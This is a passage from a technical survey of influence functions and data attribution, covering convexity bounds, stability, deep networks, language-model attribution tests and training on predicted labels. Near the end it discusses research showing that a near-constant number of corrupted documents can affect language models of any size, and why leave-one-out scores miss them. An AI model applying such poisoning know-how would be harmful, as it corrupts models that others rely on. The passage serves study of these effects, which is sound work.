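This match between relabelling and the first-order estimate was exact in linear regression, but here it holds only to first order. In the example, the model gives x = 10 a probability of 0.328 for class 1. Retraining with 0.328 as its label moves θ by 0.117, while the influence function gives an estimate of 0.127. For this sample, the influence function estimates the effect of self-relabelling fairly well but the effect of removal very poorly.

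Changing a label from y to q shifts the parameters by (1/n)(q − y)H⁻¹x to first order. A Newton step from the old θ gives the same estimate, because the label change leaves the Hessian there unchanged.

| Change to the last sample | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retrained | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.127 | 0.848 | 1.270 | 8.20 |
| Relabel it with the model's own 0.328 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.117 | 8.20 |
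| Flip its label to class 1 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 1.270 | 25.0 |

In this case, flipping the label moves θ no further than removing the sample does. Once θ is near 1.2, the model is almost certain that x = 10 belongs to class 1, so a label of 1 has practically no effect on θ.

### A limit from strong convexity

The last column of the table comes from a proof. A function is λ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least λ in every direction. Each sample's loss is convex, so its curvature is never negative. The penalty alone therefore makes J λ-strongly convex, whatever the data.

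Let J′ be the objective after some change to the data, and θ′ its minimum. Strong convexity implies that

(∇J′(θ) − ∇J′(θ′))ᵀ(θ − θ′) ≥ λ‖θ − θ′‖²

The gradient ∇J′(θ′) is zero, and the left side is at most ‖∇J′(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by λ‖θ − θ′‖ gives

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ‖∇J′(θ)‖ / λ

The right side needs no retraining. The old gradient ∇J(θ) is zero, so only the altered sample contributes to ∇J′(θ). Write p_y for the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Removal leaves a gradient of length (1 − p_y)‖x‖/n. A flip leaves one of length ‖x‖/n, because the prediction cancels, as it did for softmax classifiers. Hence:

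- removal moves θ by at most (1 − p_y)‖x‖/(λn)
- a label flip moves θ by at most ‖x‖/(λn)

With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, ‖x‖ = 1 and p_y = 0.99, removing the sample changes the parameters by at most 0.0001, and flipping its label changes them by at most 0.01. Replacing the label y with a predicted probability q changes them by at most |q − y|‖x‖/(λn), which equals the removal bound when q is the model's prediction.

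The bounds for single flips add up over several flips, and they also limit how much predictions can change. If the model assigns a test input of length 1 to class 1 with probability 0.9, the input's score θᵀx is 2.197. With the same n and λ, and no input longer than 1, each flip changes that score by at most 0.01. Flipping any 219 of the 10,000 labels therefore changes the score by at most 2.19, which is too little to change the predicted class.

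Some common training choices break the conditions of the proof. For example, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) penalises the weights but not the intercept, a constant added to every score. The penalty then provides no minimum curvature for the intercept, and the bound fails as stated. The proof also requires the optimiser to reach the minimum. When λ = 0.01, an optimiser that stops at a gradient of length 0.0001 may, by the same inequality, still be 0.01 away from the minimum, which is as far as a flip could move θ.

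Retraining after a removal often averages over n − 1 samples instead of n, which strengthens the data relative to the penalty and can add about ‖θ‖/n to the parameters' movement. For p_y to reach 0.99 on an input of length 1, ‖θ‖ must be at least 4.6, so the allowance for this extra movement is at least 0.00046, more than four times the removal bound.

### Replacement, privacy and generalisation

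An attacker who replaces a whole sample removes one gradient and adds another. If no sample's gradient is longer than L, the new objective's gradient at the old θ has length at most 2L/n, and θ moves by at most 2L/(λn). Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved this bound for L = 1, which covers logistic regression when no input is longer than 1. In differential privacy, this is a bound on the global sensitivity of θ.

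In the numerical example, the limit is 0.02, but it can be smaller for a known dataset. Replacing the sample that has p_y = 0.99 removes a gradient of length 0.01 and adds one of length at most 1, so θ moves by at most 1.01/100 = 0.0101.

The same bound helps explain why a model trained on some data performs similarly on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call an algorithm uniformly stable if removing any one sample from any dataset changes the loss on every possible test point by at most a fixed amount β. Replacing a sample changes the loss by at most γ, where γ ≤ 2β. The loss changes by at most L for each unit that θ moves, so regularised logistic regression has β ≤ L²/(λn) and γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

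The generalisation gap, the difference between training loss and loss on new data, is on average at most γ, here 0.02. This follows from comparing two models on a fresh test point, one trained on the original dataset and one trained with the test point in place of sample i. Averaged over random datasets, the first model's loss on the point equals the loss on new data, and the second model's equals the training loss. The two training sets differ in only one sample, so these losses differ by at most γ.

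A guarantee for a single training run costs more. With probability at least 1 − δ, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the true loss by the training loss plus

2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where M is the largest possible loss. For λ = 0.01 and inputs no longer than 1, M is about 11.8, because θ = 0 has an objective value of only 0.69 and the minimum cannot be worse. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 5.1. This is vacuous for practical purposes, since a model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69.

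The trouble is the product of γ and √n. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, γ is also of order 1/√n, and the bound never approaches zero however much data arrives. Feldman and Vondrák improved the rate in 2018 and 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy did so again in 2020. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then removed the last unwanted factor, log n. Up to constants, the gap is now at most

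γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n)

With its constants included, the new limit is about 6.2 at n = 10,000, slightly worse than the limit from the 2002 formula. At a million samples and the same λ, the new limit is 0.13 and the old one is 0.50.

*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proves that no better rate follows from γ and M alone. The proof constructs a stable learner with a very large number of random features. Occasionally one feature lines up with the training samples by chance and the learner relies on it, so the training loss is lower than the loss on new data. No single sample has much effect on the outcome, yet the gap between the two losses is as large as the upper bound permits, up to a constant. A sharper guarantee for a particular method therefore has to use some other property, such as the curvature of its loss.

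Stability also does not guarantee a low training loss. A very large λ makes a model extremely stable by holding θ near zero, where it predicts about 50% for every input. Stability does not apply directly to the error rate either, because each prediction is either right or wrong, and changing one training sample can move its loss from 0 to 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a loss that rises gradually as an input approaches the decision boundary.

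### Why the bound loosens as λ falls

The true response to a small change depends on H, which combines λ with the curvature from the data. The guaranteed bound uses only λ, which amounts to taking the data's curvature as zero. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 0.1 along the direction of x, and that this curvature stays fixed. For a flipped label with ‖x‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound and the first-order estimate are then as follows.

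| λ | Guaranteed bound | First-order estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00091 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00099 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00100 | 1,001 |

The estimate levels off because the data replace the penalty as the main source of curvature, while the bound keeps growing. But the bound is nearly right in some directions. If a word occurs in only one email, no other sample's loss depends on that word's weight, so λ provides almost all the curvature in that direction.

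Penalties used in practice tend to be near the bottom of the table. Koh and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, and the values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.022 in the convention used here. On their dataset of 24,177 texts about chemicals and diseases, with λ = 0.0001, the flip bound would be 0.41‖x‖.

More data does not necessarily tighten the flip bound when λ is chosen to minimise test loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, cite a result from learning theory that this λ is proportional to d/n. Then λn is proportional to d, and the bound is of order ‖x‖/d at any sample size, even though the actual effect of one label keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

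### How accurate the two estimates are

Koh and colleagues tested both estimates on much larger changes by comparing them with retraining. They removed groups of similar samples, making up between 0.25% and 25% of the data, from five datasets. Influence functions ranked the groups' effects almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but mostly underestimated their size, which Newton steps estimated much more accurately.

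Their theory could not explain why the rankings were so good or why Newton steps were so much more accurate. They proved a bound on the Newton step's error, but it has the cube of the smallest guaranteed curvature in its denominator, so it is very large when the penalty is small. They also constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate for a group has the opposite sign to the Newton step, so the good rankings on real data are not mathematically guaranteed.

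Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that earlier proofs rely on a minimum curvature over all parameters that training might reach. In logistic regression, the data cannot guarantee a positive minimum, because as θ grows, predictions approach 0 or 1 and p(1 − p) approaches 0, leaving only the curvature from the regularisation term, λ. When λ is proportional to d/n, the earlier error bound for removing k samples scales like k²n/d², so it loosens as n grows.

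Their own theorem requires curvature only near the Newton estimate. Suppose the objective for the remaining samples has curvature at least c within a distance r of that estimate, and the Hessian changes so little along the Newton step that the gradient at the estimate has size at most b. If b/c is smaller than r, the retrained parameters lie within b/c of the estimate. The reasoning is the same as for the strong-convexity bound, but it starts from a much better point and uses the actual curvature there.

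In the four-sample example, after the last sample is removed, the gradient at the Newton estimate is 0.155, and the curvature is at least about 0.19 everywhere within 0.83 of the estimate. The retrained θ must therefore lie within 0.82 of the estimate. Since the estimate is 0.85 from the original θ, removal moves θ by at most 0.85 + 0.82 = 1.67. This bound is much closer to the true change of 1.27 than the earlier guarantee of 8.20.

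To turn these conditions into rates, Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression with normally distributed features, where both d and k are far below √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the distances in parameter space are:

| Distance | Random set of k samples | Worst set of k samples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

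They proved matching lower bounds for all four entries, so in this setting the rates describe the actual errors, not just upper bounds on them. For a single sample, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about √d. Removing one sample moves θ by roughly √d/n, so the relative error is about d/n for the influence function and √d/n for the Newton step. With 100 features and 100,000 samples, these errors are 0.1% for the influence function and 0.01% for the Newton step, ignoring constants and logarithms. When k is much larger than d, the Newton step keeps its advantage for random sets, but for the worst set both errors grow like k².

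The one-sample corrections of *Rescaled Influence Functions* nearly match the Newton step on worst-case sets. They are less accurate on large random sets, because removing k samples at random lowers the curvature by a fraction of about k/n in every direction, and single-sample corrections don't account for this. Multiplying the sum of the corrections by n/(n − k) removes most of the error.

These results explain why the Newton step is so much more accurate, one of the questions Koh and colleagues left open, and why bounds based on the smallest global curvature were so pessimistic. They do not fully explain the good rankings on real data, because the analysis concerns the size of the errors and not their direction. The proven rates also cover a regime in which both estimates are already accurate for single samples, while influence functions fail most visibly when d is close to n. Rubinstein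 and Hopkins expect similar rates for random sets there. In one of their simulations, with 512 features and 65,536 samples (d = 2√n), the Newton step was still substantially more accurate.

Without convexity, the theorem guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the Newton estimate. Retraining may end at a different one.

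## Influence estimates in deep networks and language models

Regularised logistic regression has a single minimum, so an influence estimate can be compared with one correct answer. Deep networks lack this property, but in 2017 Koh and Liang tested the formula on one, a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added 0.01 to all its eigenvalues before inverting it, a correction called damping. They then took the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image and retrained the network without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

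To save time, they did not retrain from scratch. They removed the image and continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps.

They also used influence estimates to choose tiny changes to training images of dogs and fish. Altering one of the 1,800 images, too slightly for a person to notice, changed the predicted class of 57% of the test images they targeted, and altering ten changed it for all but one of the 591. They retrained only the top layer of a large network, which is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a deep network responds when all its layers can change.

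### Where the derivation fails

*Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) uses a network small enough to work through by hand, with two weights and output f(x) = w₁w₂x. The training samples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits both samples perfectly, so the solutions form a curve instead of a single point.

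Suppose training ends at (1, 2), where the Hessian has rows (20, 10) and (10, 5). Its eigenvalues are 25, for movement across the curve, and 0, for movement along it. The zero eigenvalue makes the Hessian singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and the influence function requires that inverse.

Stopping early causes a different problem because the Hessian can be indefinite, with both positive and negative eigenvalues. If training overshoots the curve slightly and stops at (1, 2.1), the smaller eigenvalue is about −0.39. The Hessian still has an inverse, but in the direction of the negative eigenvalue the formula moves towards a maximum of the loss. The gradient at (1, 2.1) is also nonzero, although the derivation assumes it is zero.

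Having many minima also makes the effect of a label ambiguous. Suppose the second label changes from 4 to 4.5, so the minima now satisfy w₁w₂ = 2.2. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the starting point determines where on this curve training ends. Retraining from the original starting point gives (1.08, 2.04), which is 0.09 from the old solution (1, 2), and the damped influence estimate gives the same answer to two decimals. But training on the original data from two equal positive weights ends at (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.72 from (1, 2), eight times as far as the label change moved the parameters.

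Activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, also make influence harder to estimate. Koh and Liang studied a kink in the loss of a linear support vector machine. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink and doesn't indicate how close a sample is to it, so the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing samples. When they smoothed the kink for the estimate, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95.

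### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result from the 2,616-parameter network held for other networks. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay, like the penalty in logistic regression, adds curvature to the loss. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates also became less accurate as depth increased.

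On MNIST, Basu and colleagues looked at the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most. The correlation was 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. On CIFAR-10, however, most correlations were above 0.6, and some networks did better without weight decay. VGG13's correlation was 0.79 without it and 0.67 with it. The correlations varied with architecture, dataset and test image, and the researchers could not say exactly why.

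The estimates were worst on ImageNet, where the correlations were below 0.15. But the retrained models were an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all 1.2 million images, its loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image, so the low correlations may be due as much to the retraining as to the estimates.

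The correlations also depend on which samples a study removes. On the small MNIST network, the correlations were high for the most influential training images but dropped sharply for images with low influence scores. A test on randomly chosen samples is therefore much harder to pass than the one Koh and Liang ran, because most samples' effects are small compared with the noise.

### What the damped estimate tracks

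Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. Practical estimates usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the usual losses this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a damping term λ makes it invertible. The resulting estimate is a first-order approximation to the minimum of this objective:

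(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n)·L(x, y; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the parameter vector at which training stopped, and (x, y) is the removed sample. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on sample i has moved from its output at θˢ. The minimum depends on how much weight is taken from the removed sample, and Bae and colleagues call this function the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

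For a classifier, Dᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on sample i with the model's own earlier probabilities as the label, minus the lowest value this loss can take. The recorded label cancels out, so the first term trains the model to reproduce its old predictions, much as distillation trains one model on another's predictions. The second term pushes up the loss on the removed sample, which undoes the influence of its label, and the third keeps θ near θˢ.

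θˢ minimises this objective exactly before the removal, no matter how early training stopped. The PBRF measures how θ moves when the model unlearns one label while changing its other predictions as little as possible. The leave-one-out effect differs because retraining fits the recorded labels of the remaining samples again and may change many other predictions.

Bae and colleagues split the difference between the estimate and full retraining into five parts:

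- The warm-start gap comes from estimating a response near the finished model, while retraining begins at the original starting point.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises distance from θˢ.
- The non-convergence gap comes from stopping early. Retraining continues to improve the model on all samples, and this improvement has nothing to do with the one removed.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing the response with a straight line.
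- Solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately.

For most of the neural networks tested, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. In a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of reference for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
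|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 randomly chosen samples per model. With 20 points, a correlation between about -0.44 and 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero. The contrast with the last column is still very clear, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

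Whether these results are reassuring depends on what the estimate is for. Someone looking for mislabelled samples can use the PBRF, because a label that the model had to memorise still stands out. Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF better than retraining at isolating one sample's effect when training has stopped early. But someone who wants to know what the model would have been without a given sample needs the leave-one-out effect, which these results suggest the estimate barely tracks. High agreement with the PBRF doesn't show otherwise, because the PBRF was constructed to match what the estimate computes.

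The PBRF has nonetheless become a common reference for influence estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for language models and interpreted the scores in terms of the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates for groups of samples with the PBRF instead of with retraining. Estimates for groups need particular care because Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as more samples are removed.

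### Following the whole set of solutions

Wang and colleagues respond to the problem of many minima by studying the entire set of solutions, S(x), where x stands for all the training inputs. They ask whether S has a "Lipschitz-like" property:

S(x′) ∩ U ⊂ S(x) + κ‖x − x′‖B

U is a neighbourhood of the current solution and B is a ball of radius 1. In words, every solution for the new data that lies in U is within κ‖x − x′‖ of some solution for the old data. The constant κ limits how far the set of solutions can move, although training might still end at a different point in that set.

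To estimate the new set, they linearise the condition that the gradient is zero and keep all the solutions of the resulting equations. If the Hessian is invertible, the only solution is the ordinary influence estimate. In the two-weight example, they reduce the inputs from 1 and 2 to 0.8 and 1.6 and leave the labels at 2 and 4. Starting from (1, 2), the linearised condition is 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4, where v₁ and v₂ are the changes in the weights. Its solutions form a line parallel to the tangent of the original solution curve at (1, 2).

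The shortest move that satisfies the equation has length 0.179, and Wang and colleagues give about 0.178 as the radius by which the old set expands. But the new solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = 2.5, and the closest one to (1, 2) is 0.215 away. The radius is a local, first-order estimate, not a sound bound on this perturbation. The theorem guarantees that suitable neighbourhoods exist but does not specify their size.

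Their proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with squared loss, and it allows changes to inputs but not to labels. It makes two assumptions:

- The network is overparameterised, with enough capacity to fit the training data with zero error.
- A certain matrix has full rank. Its columns give the response of the loss gradient to a small change in each weight and in each coordinate of the altered input. Full rank means that these changes together can push the gradient in any direction.

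An invertible Hessian is sufficient but not necessary for the rank condition. However, the two assumptions can conflict. When a network fits all n samples exactly, each column of the matrix is a combination of the n gradients of the network's outputs, so the rank is at most n, and a network with more weights than samples cannot satisfy the condition. The two-weight example also fails it, because every column is a multiple of (2, 1) and the rank is 1 instead of 2.

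Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some networks do not meet the method's assumptions but say the estimates can still be reasonably accurate. In their test on ResNet-56, an image classifier, altering one of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images raised the loss on that image from near zero to 0.0041. Applying the method's weight change reduced it to 0.000019. The new weights therefore fit the altered image, but this does not show that retraining would have produced them.

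### Fisher information and K-FAC

For large networks, the curvature matrix (the Hessian) is too big to store or invert. For a model with 100 million parameters, it has 10¹⁶ entries. Most practical methods therefore approximate it, often starting from the Fisher information.

For an input x, the Fisher information is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss, over labels drawn at random from *the model's own predictions*. If a model gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a fox, the gradient for "cat" gets a weight of 0.9 and the gradient for "fox" a weight of 0.1. In the notation used earlier for softmax classifiers, the result is

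F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Averaged over the training inputs, this equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for the cross-entropy loss. As in logistic regression, the recorded labels do not appear in it.

Some methods use the recorded labels instead, which gives the *empirical* Fisher information. The difference is large for a mislabelled sample. Suppose a logistic regression gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, but the recorded label is class 0. The sample contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 times xxᵀ to the true Fisher information and 0.99² ≈ 0.98 times xxᵀ to the empirical version, or about 100 times as much. Because influence estimates divide by curvature, this extra apparent curvature can lower the estimated influence of the wrong label.

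K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Fisher information matrix in a form that is small enough to store and invert. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block for each weight matrix. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, or 589,824 weights, the block still has about 348 billion entries. The gradient of such a layer is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so the block becomes the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two smaller matrices have about 1.2 million entries in total, and inverting them gives the inverse of the whole block.

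### Prediction error times predictive variance

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* takes a Bayesian approach to the choice of matrix. It describes training as repeated updates to a probability distribution over parameters, usually a Gaussian defined by its mean and its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance. Each sample contributes a natural gradient to the update. A natural gradient is an ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of a Fisher information matrix, in this case that of the distribution over parameters. To estimate the effect of removing a group of samples, the equation adds up their natural gradients and takes that step in reverse.

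For linear regression, this gives the exact leave-one-out effect, because the natural gradient contains both the sample's gradient and its curvature. For deep networks, the method usually leaves S unchanged to save computation. The estimated change in the parameters is then S⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on sample i. If S is the Hessian, this is the influence function.

To first order, removing sample i then changes the model's output on that sample by

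vᵢ · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the prediction error, and vᵢ is the predictive variance, meaning the model's uncertainty about its output on xᵢ. The variance is large when few other samples constrain the directions in parameter space that matter for xᵢ. In linear regression, vᵢ is the leverage, so the product is too small for unusual inputs, like the first-order estimate there. Using the variance of a model trained without the sample makes it exact.

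A high influence score requires both error and variance, so a confident mistake or a correct but uncertain prediction can have low influence. The product of error and variance also explains the mislabelled and unusual shark pictures mentioned earlier.

Unlike ordinary influence functions, the equation can be applied during training, before any minimum has been reached. It also suggests that the matrix should match the optimiser. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the sensitivity of a sample is its gradient. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step, so the gradient is rescaled in the same way.

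*The Memory Perturbation Equation* compared its estimates with the results of retraining on three image datasets, each with a different network, and found a good correlation. A small fraction of samples accounted for most of the sensitivity, and this concentration grew during training. The estimates also predicted how well a model would perform if a whole class of clothing images were removed from its training data. Shirts and pullovers were the most sensitive classes, and bags and trousers were the least.

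The sum of the estimated leave-one-out losses closely followed the loss on new data, even during training. How closely it did so depended on the quality of S. An optimiser that maintained its own estimate of the variance did better than stochastic gradient descent with a K-FAC approximation, and a simple diagonal approximation worked poorly. A good match in total loss is weaker evidence that the scores for individual samples are accurate, since their errors can average out.

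### A controlled test on language models

A language model's training text is too large for anyone to retrain the model without each passage in turn, so researchers have often judged influence scores by whether the top passages look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a stricter test. They split the training text into passages with a chosen property, such as a rule of grammar, and passages without it, then trained one model on everything and another only on the second group. If only the first model learned the property, the removed passages were evidently responsible, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

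The models were of the GPT-2 type and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is small by current standards, but it made repeated training affordable. The three influence methods differ in their treatment of curvature:

- **GradSim** ignores it and compares the gradients of the training passage and the test sentence directly.
- **TrackStar** estimates it from the gradients on recorded text, which gives a form of the empirical Fisher information.
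- **K-FAC** approximates the true Fisher information.

All three used gradients compressed by random projection, a technique the attribution method TRAK also uses. As a baseline, Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query, without using any information about the model.

Each test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed in the property. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table shows the influence methods' highest shares for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and, in the last row, for one trained on Wikipedia.

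| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Influence methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | at most 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% | about equal to the best |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | at most 30% | 100% |
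| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | at most 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | at most 26% | lower |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so modelling the curvature helps. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", and it matches exactly those words. The comparison on facts is somewhat unfair to BM25, because subtracting the incorrect version leaves it with little more than the name of the answer to match. It did much better when the ranking used only the correct sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BM25 found passages that support a fact more reliably than TrackStar.

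A passage without the chosen property may still have influenced the model. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but can teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine forms. Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target grammar offered indirect evidence of this kind. For facts, 66% of the top ten passages under K-FAC on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the passages with one name probably helped the model guess the answer. Others, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", seem to have ranked highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

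Facts were also harder to isolate than words that need a negation. Removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points on facts with enough support in the training text, but removing the sentences that contained words needing a negation reduced accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore scored the influence methods only on questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

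The scores were clearly related to what the models had learned, but they would be a poor basis for paying or blaming individual authors. The test was limited because it used one random seed and the methods searched a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full text. It also checked only whether a method can find a group of sentences whose joint removal matters. Similar samples in such a group can mask one another's leave-one-out effects, as in linear regression.

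### One source among many

Such masking may become more common as datasets grow. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained several component models on different but overlapping parts of the data and combined them into one generator, called an ensemble. To remove an image without retraining, they switch off every component that trained on it. For example, if three components train on images A and B, B and C, and A and C, removing A leaves only the component trained on B and C.

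The remaining components were not trained on the removed image, so it has no influence on them. They generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt, and the difference between the two pictures measures the effect of the removed image. The method avoids the approximations of influence functions, but switching off a component also discards what it learned from its other training images.

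The full study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos* (2026), it covered 24 ensembles and seven public collections, with 256 to 162,770 training images. A source could be one image, all the photographs of a person or all the works of an artist. In every setting, removing a source had less effect as the training set grew, a trend that Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. Clubic's *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image* (2026) reports that an inverse power law fitted the decline in pixel distance with an R² of 0.85. Dai and Gifford also found the trend in smaller models that they retrained from scratch, so it does not seem to be an artefact of switching off components.

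The experiments also tested the common practice of attributing a generated picture to the training image it most resembles. The estimated share of false attributions rose as the collections grew. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close match by chance, while the model depends less on any one image. Attribution decay is an average trend, though, and a large model can still memorise and reproduce particular images. The experiments used purpose-built ensembles and did not audit commercial image generators.

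A language-model result from October 2025 seems to point the other way. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a near-constant number of corrupted documents could affect models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models trained on much more clean text. If each document's influence shrank in proportion to dataset size, the number of corrupted documents needed should have grown with the dataset.

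The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the data. Dai and Gifford remove one source whose content largely overlaps with that of many others. The corrupted documents have a combined effect, and the model can learn from them an association that almost no other document mentions or contradicts. Adding clean text does little to weaken such an association, as with the word that occurs in only one email.

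A simple model shows both effects. Suppose a weight w matters only for a rare pattern, and k of the n training documents contain it. Each of the k has loss ½(w − 1)², which pulls w towards 1, and a penalty (λ/2)w² pulls it towards 0. Minimising the average loss plus the penalty gives

w = k / (k + λn)

With k = 100, λ = 10⁻⁶ and a million documents, w is 0.99. With ten million documents, the share with the pattern falls from 0.01% to 0.001%, but w is still 0.91. In the smaller dataset, removing all 100 documents with the pattern changes w by 0.99, but removing one changes it by only about 0.0001, so each document would look practically harmless by its leave-one-out score.

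## Training on labels predicted by a model

When a model predicts the labels, the whole dataset may have a combined effect, like the hundred documents in the last example, because every label reflects that model's tendencies.

### A model's own predictions

A sample labelled with the model's own full probabilities has a gradient of zero only at the θ that produced the label, where the label cancels the prediction p. Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and we store 0.6 as the label. If other samples later raise the prediction to 0.7, the sample's gradient with respect to the class 1 logit becomes 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and training on it moves the prediction back towards 0.6.

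With a penalty on large parameters, retraining a model on its own predictions changes its parameters. Fitting the samples (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) from the linear example by minimising the sum of squared errors plus θ² gives a slope of 14/15. If each fit's predictions become the labels for the next, the slope is multiplied by 14/15 each time and reaches 0.50 at the tenth fit. Each round shrinks every label by less than 7%, but the reductions compound.

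Training on the model's top class as a hard label gives the gradient Jᵀ(p − e_ŷ), where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the parameters, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e_ŷ is the one-hot vector for the predicted class ŷ. In the two-class case, the gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 1 minus the probability of ŷ, which is 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.01 at 0.99. The update always pushes the model towards more confidence in ŷ.

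Now suppose the prediction is wrong. The model has one parameter, the input is x = 1, the true class is 0, and the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, training on the predicted label raises this probability to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80 in the first three steps, and above 0.90 in nine. The first step on the recorded label would instead have lowered the parameter by 0.6. A rule that keeps only confident predictions would reject the predicted label at first and accept it later, although training has added no new information about the input.

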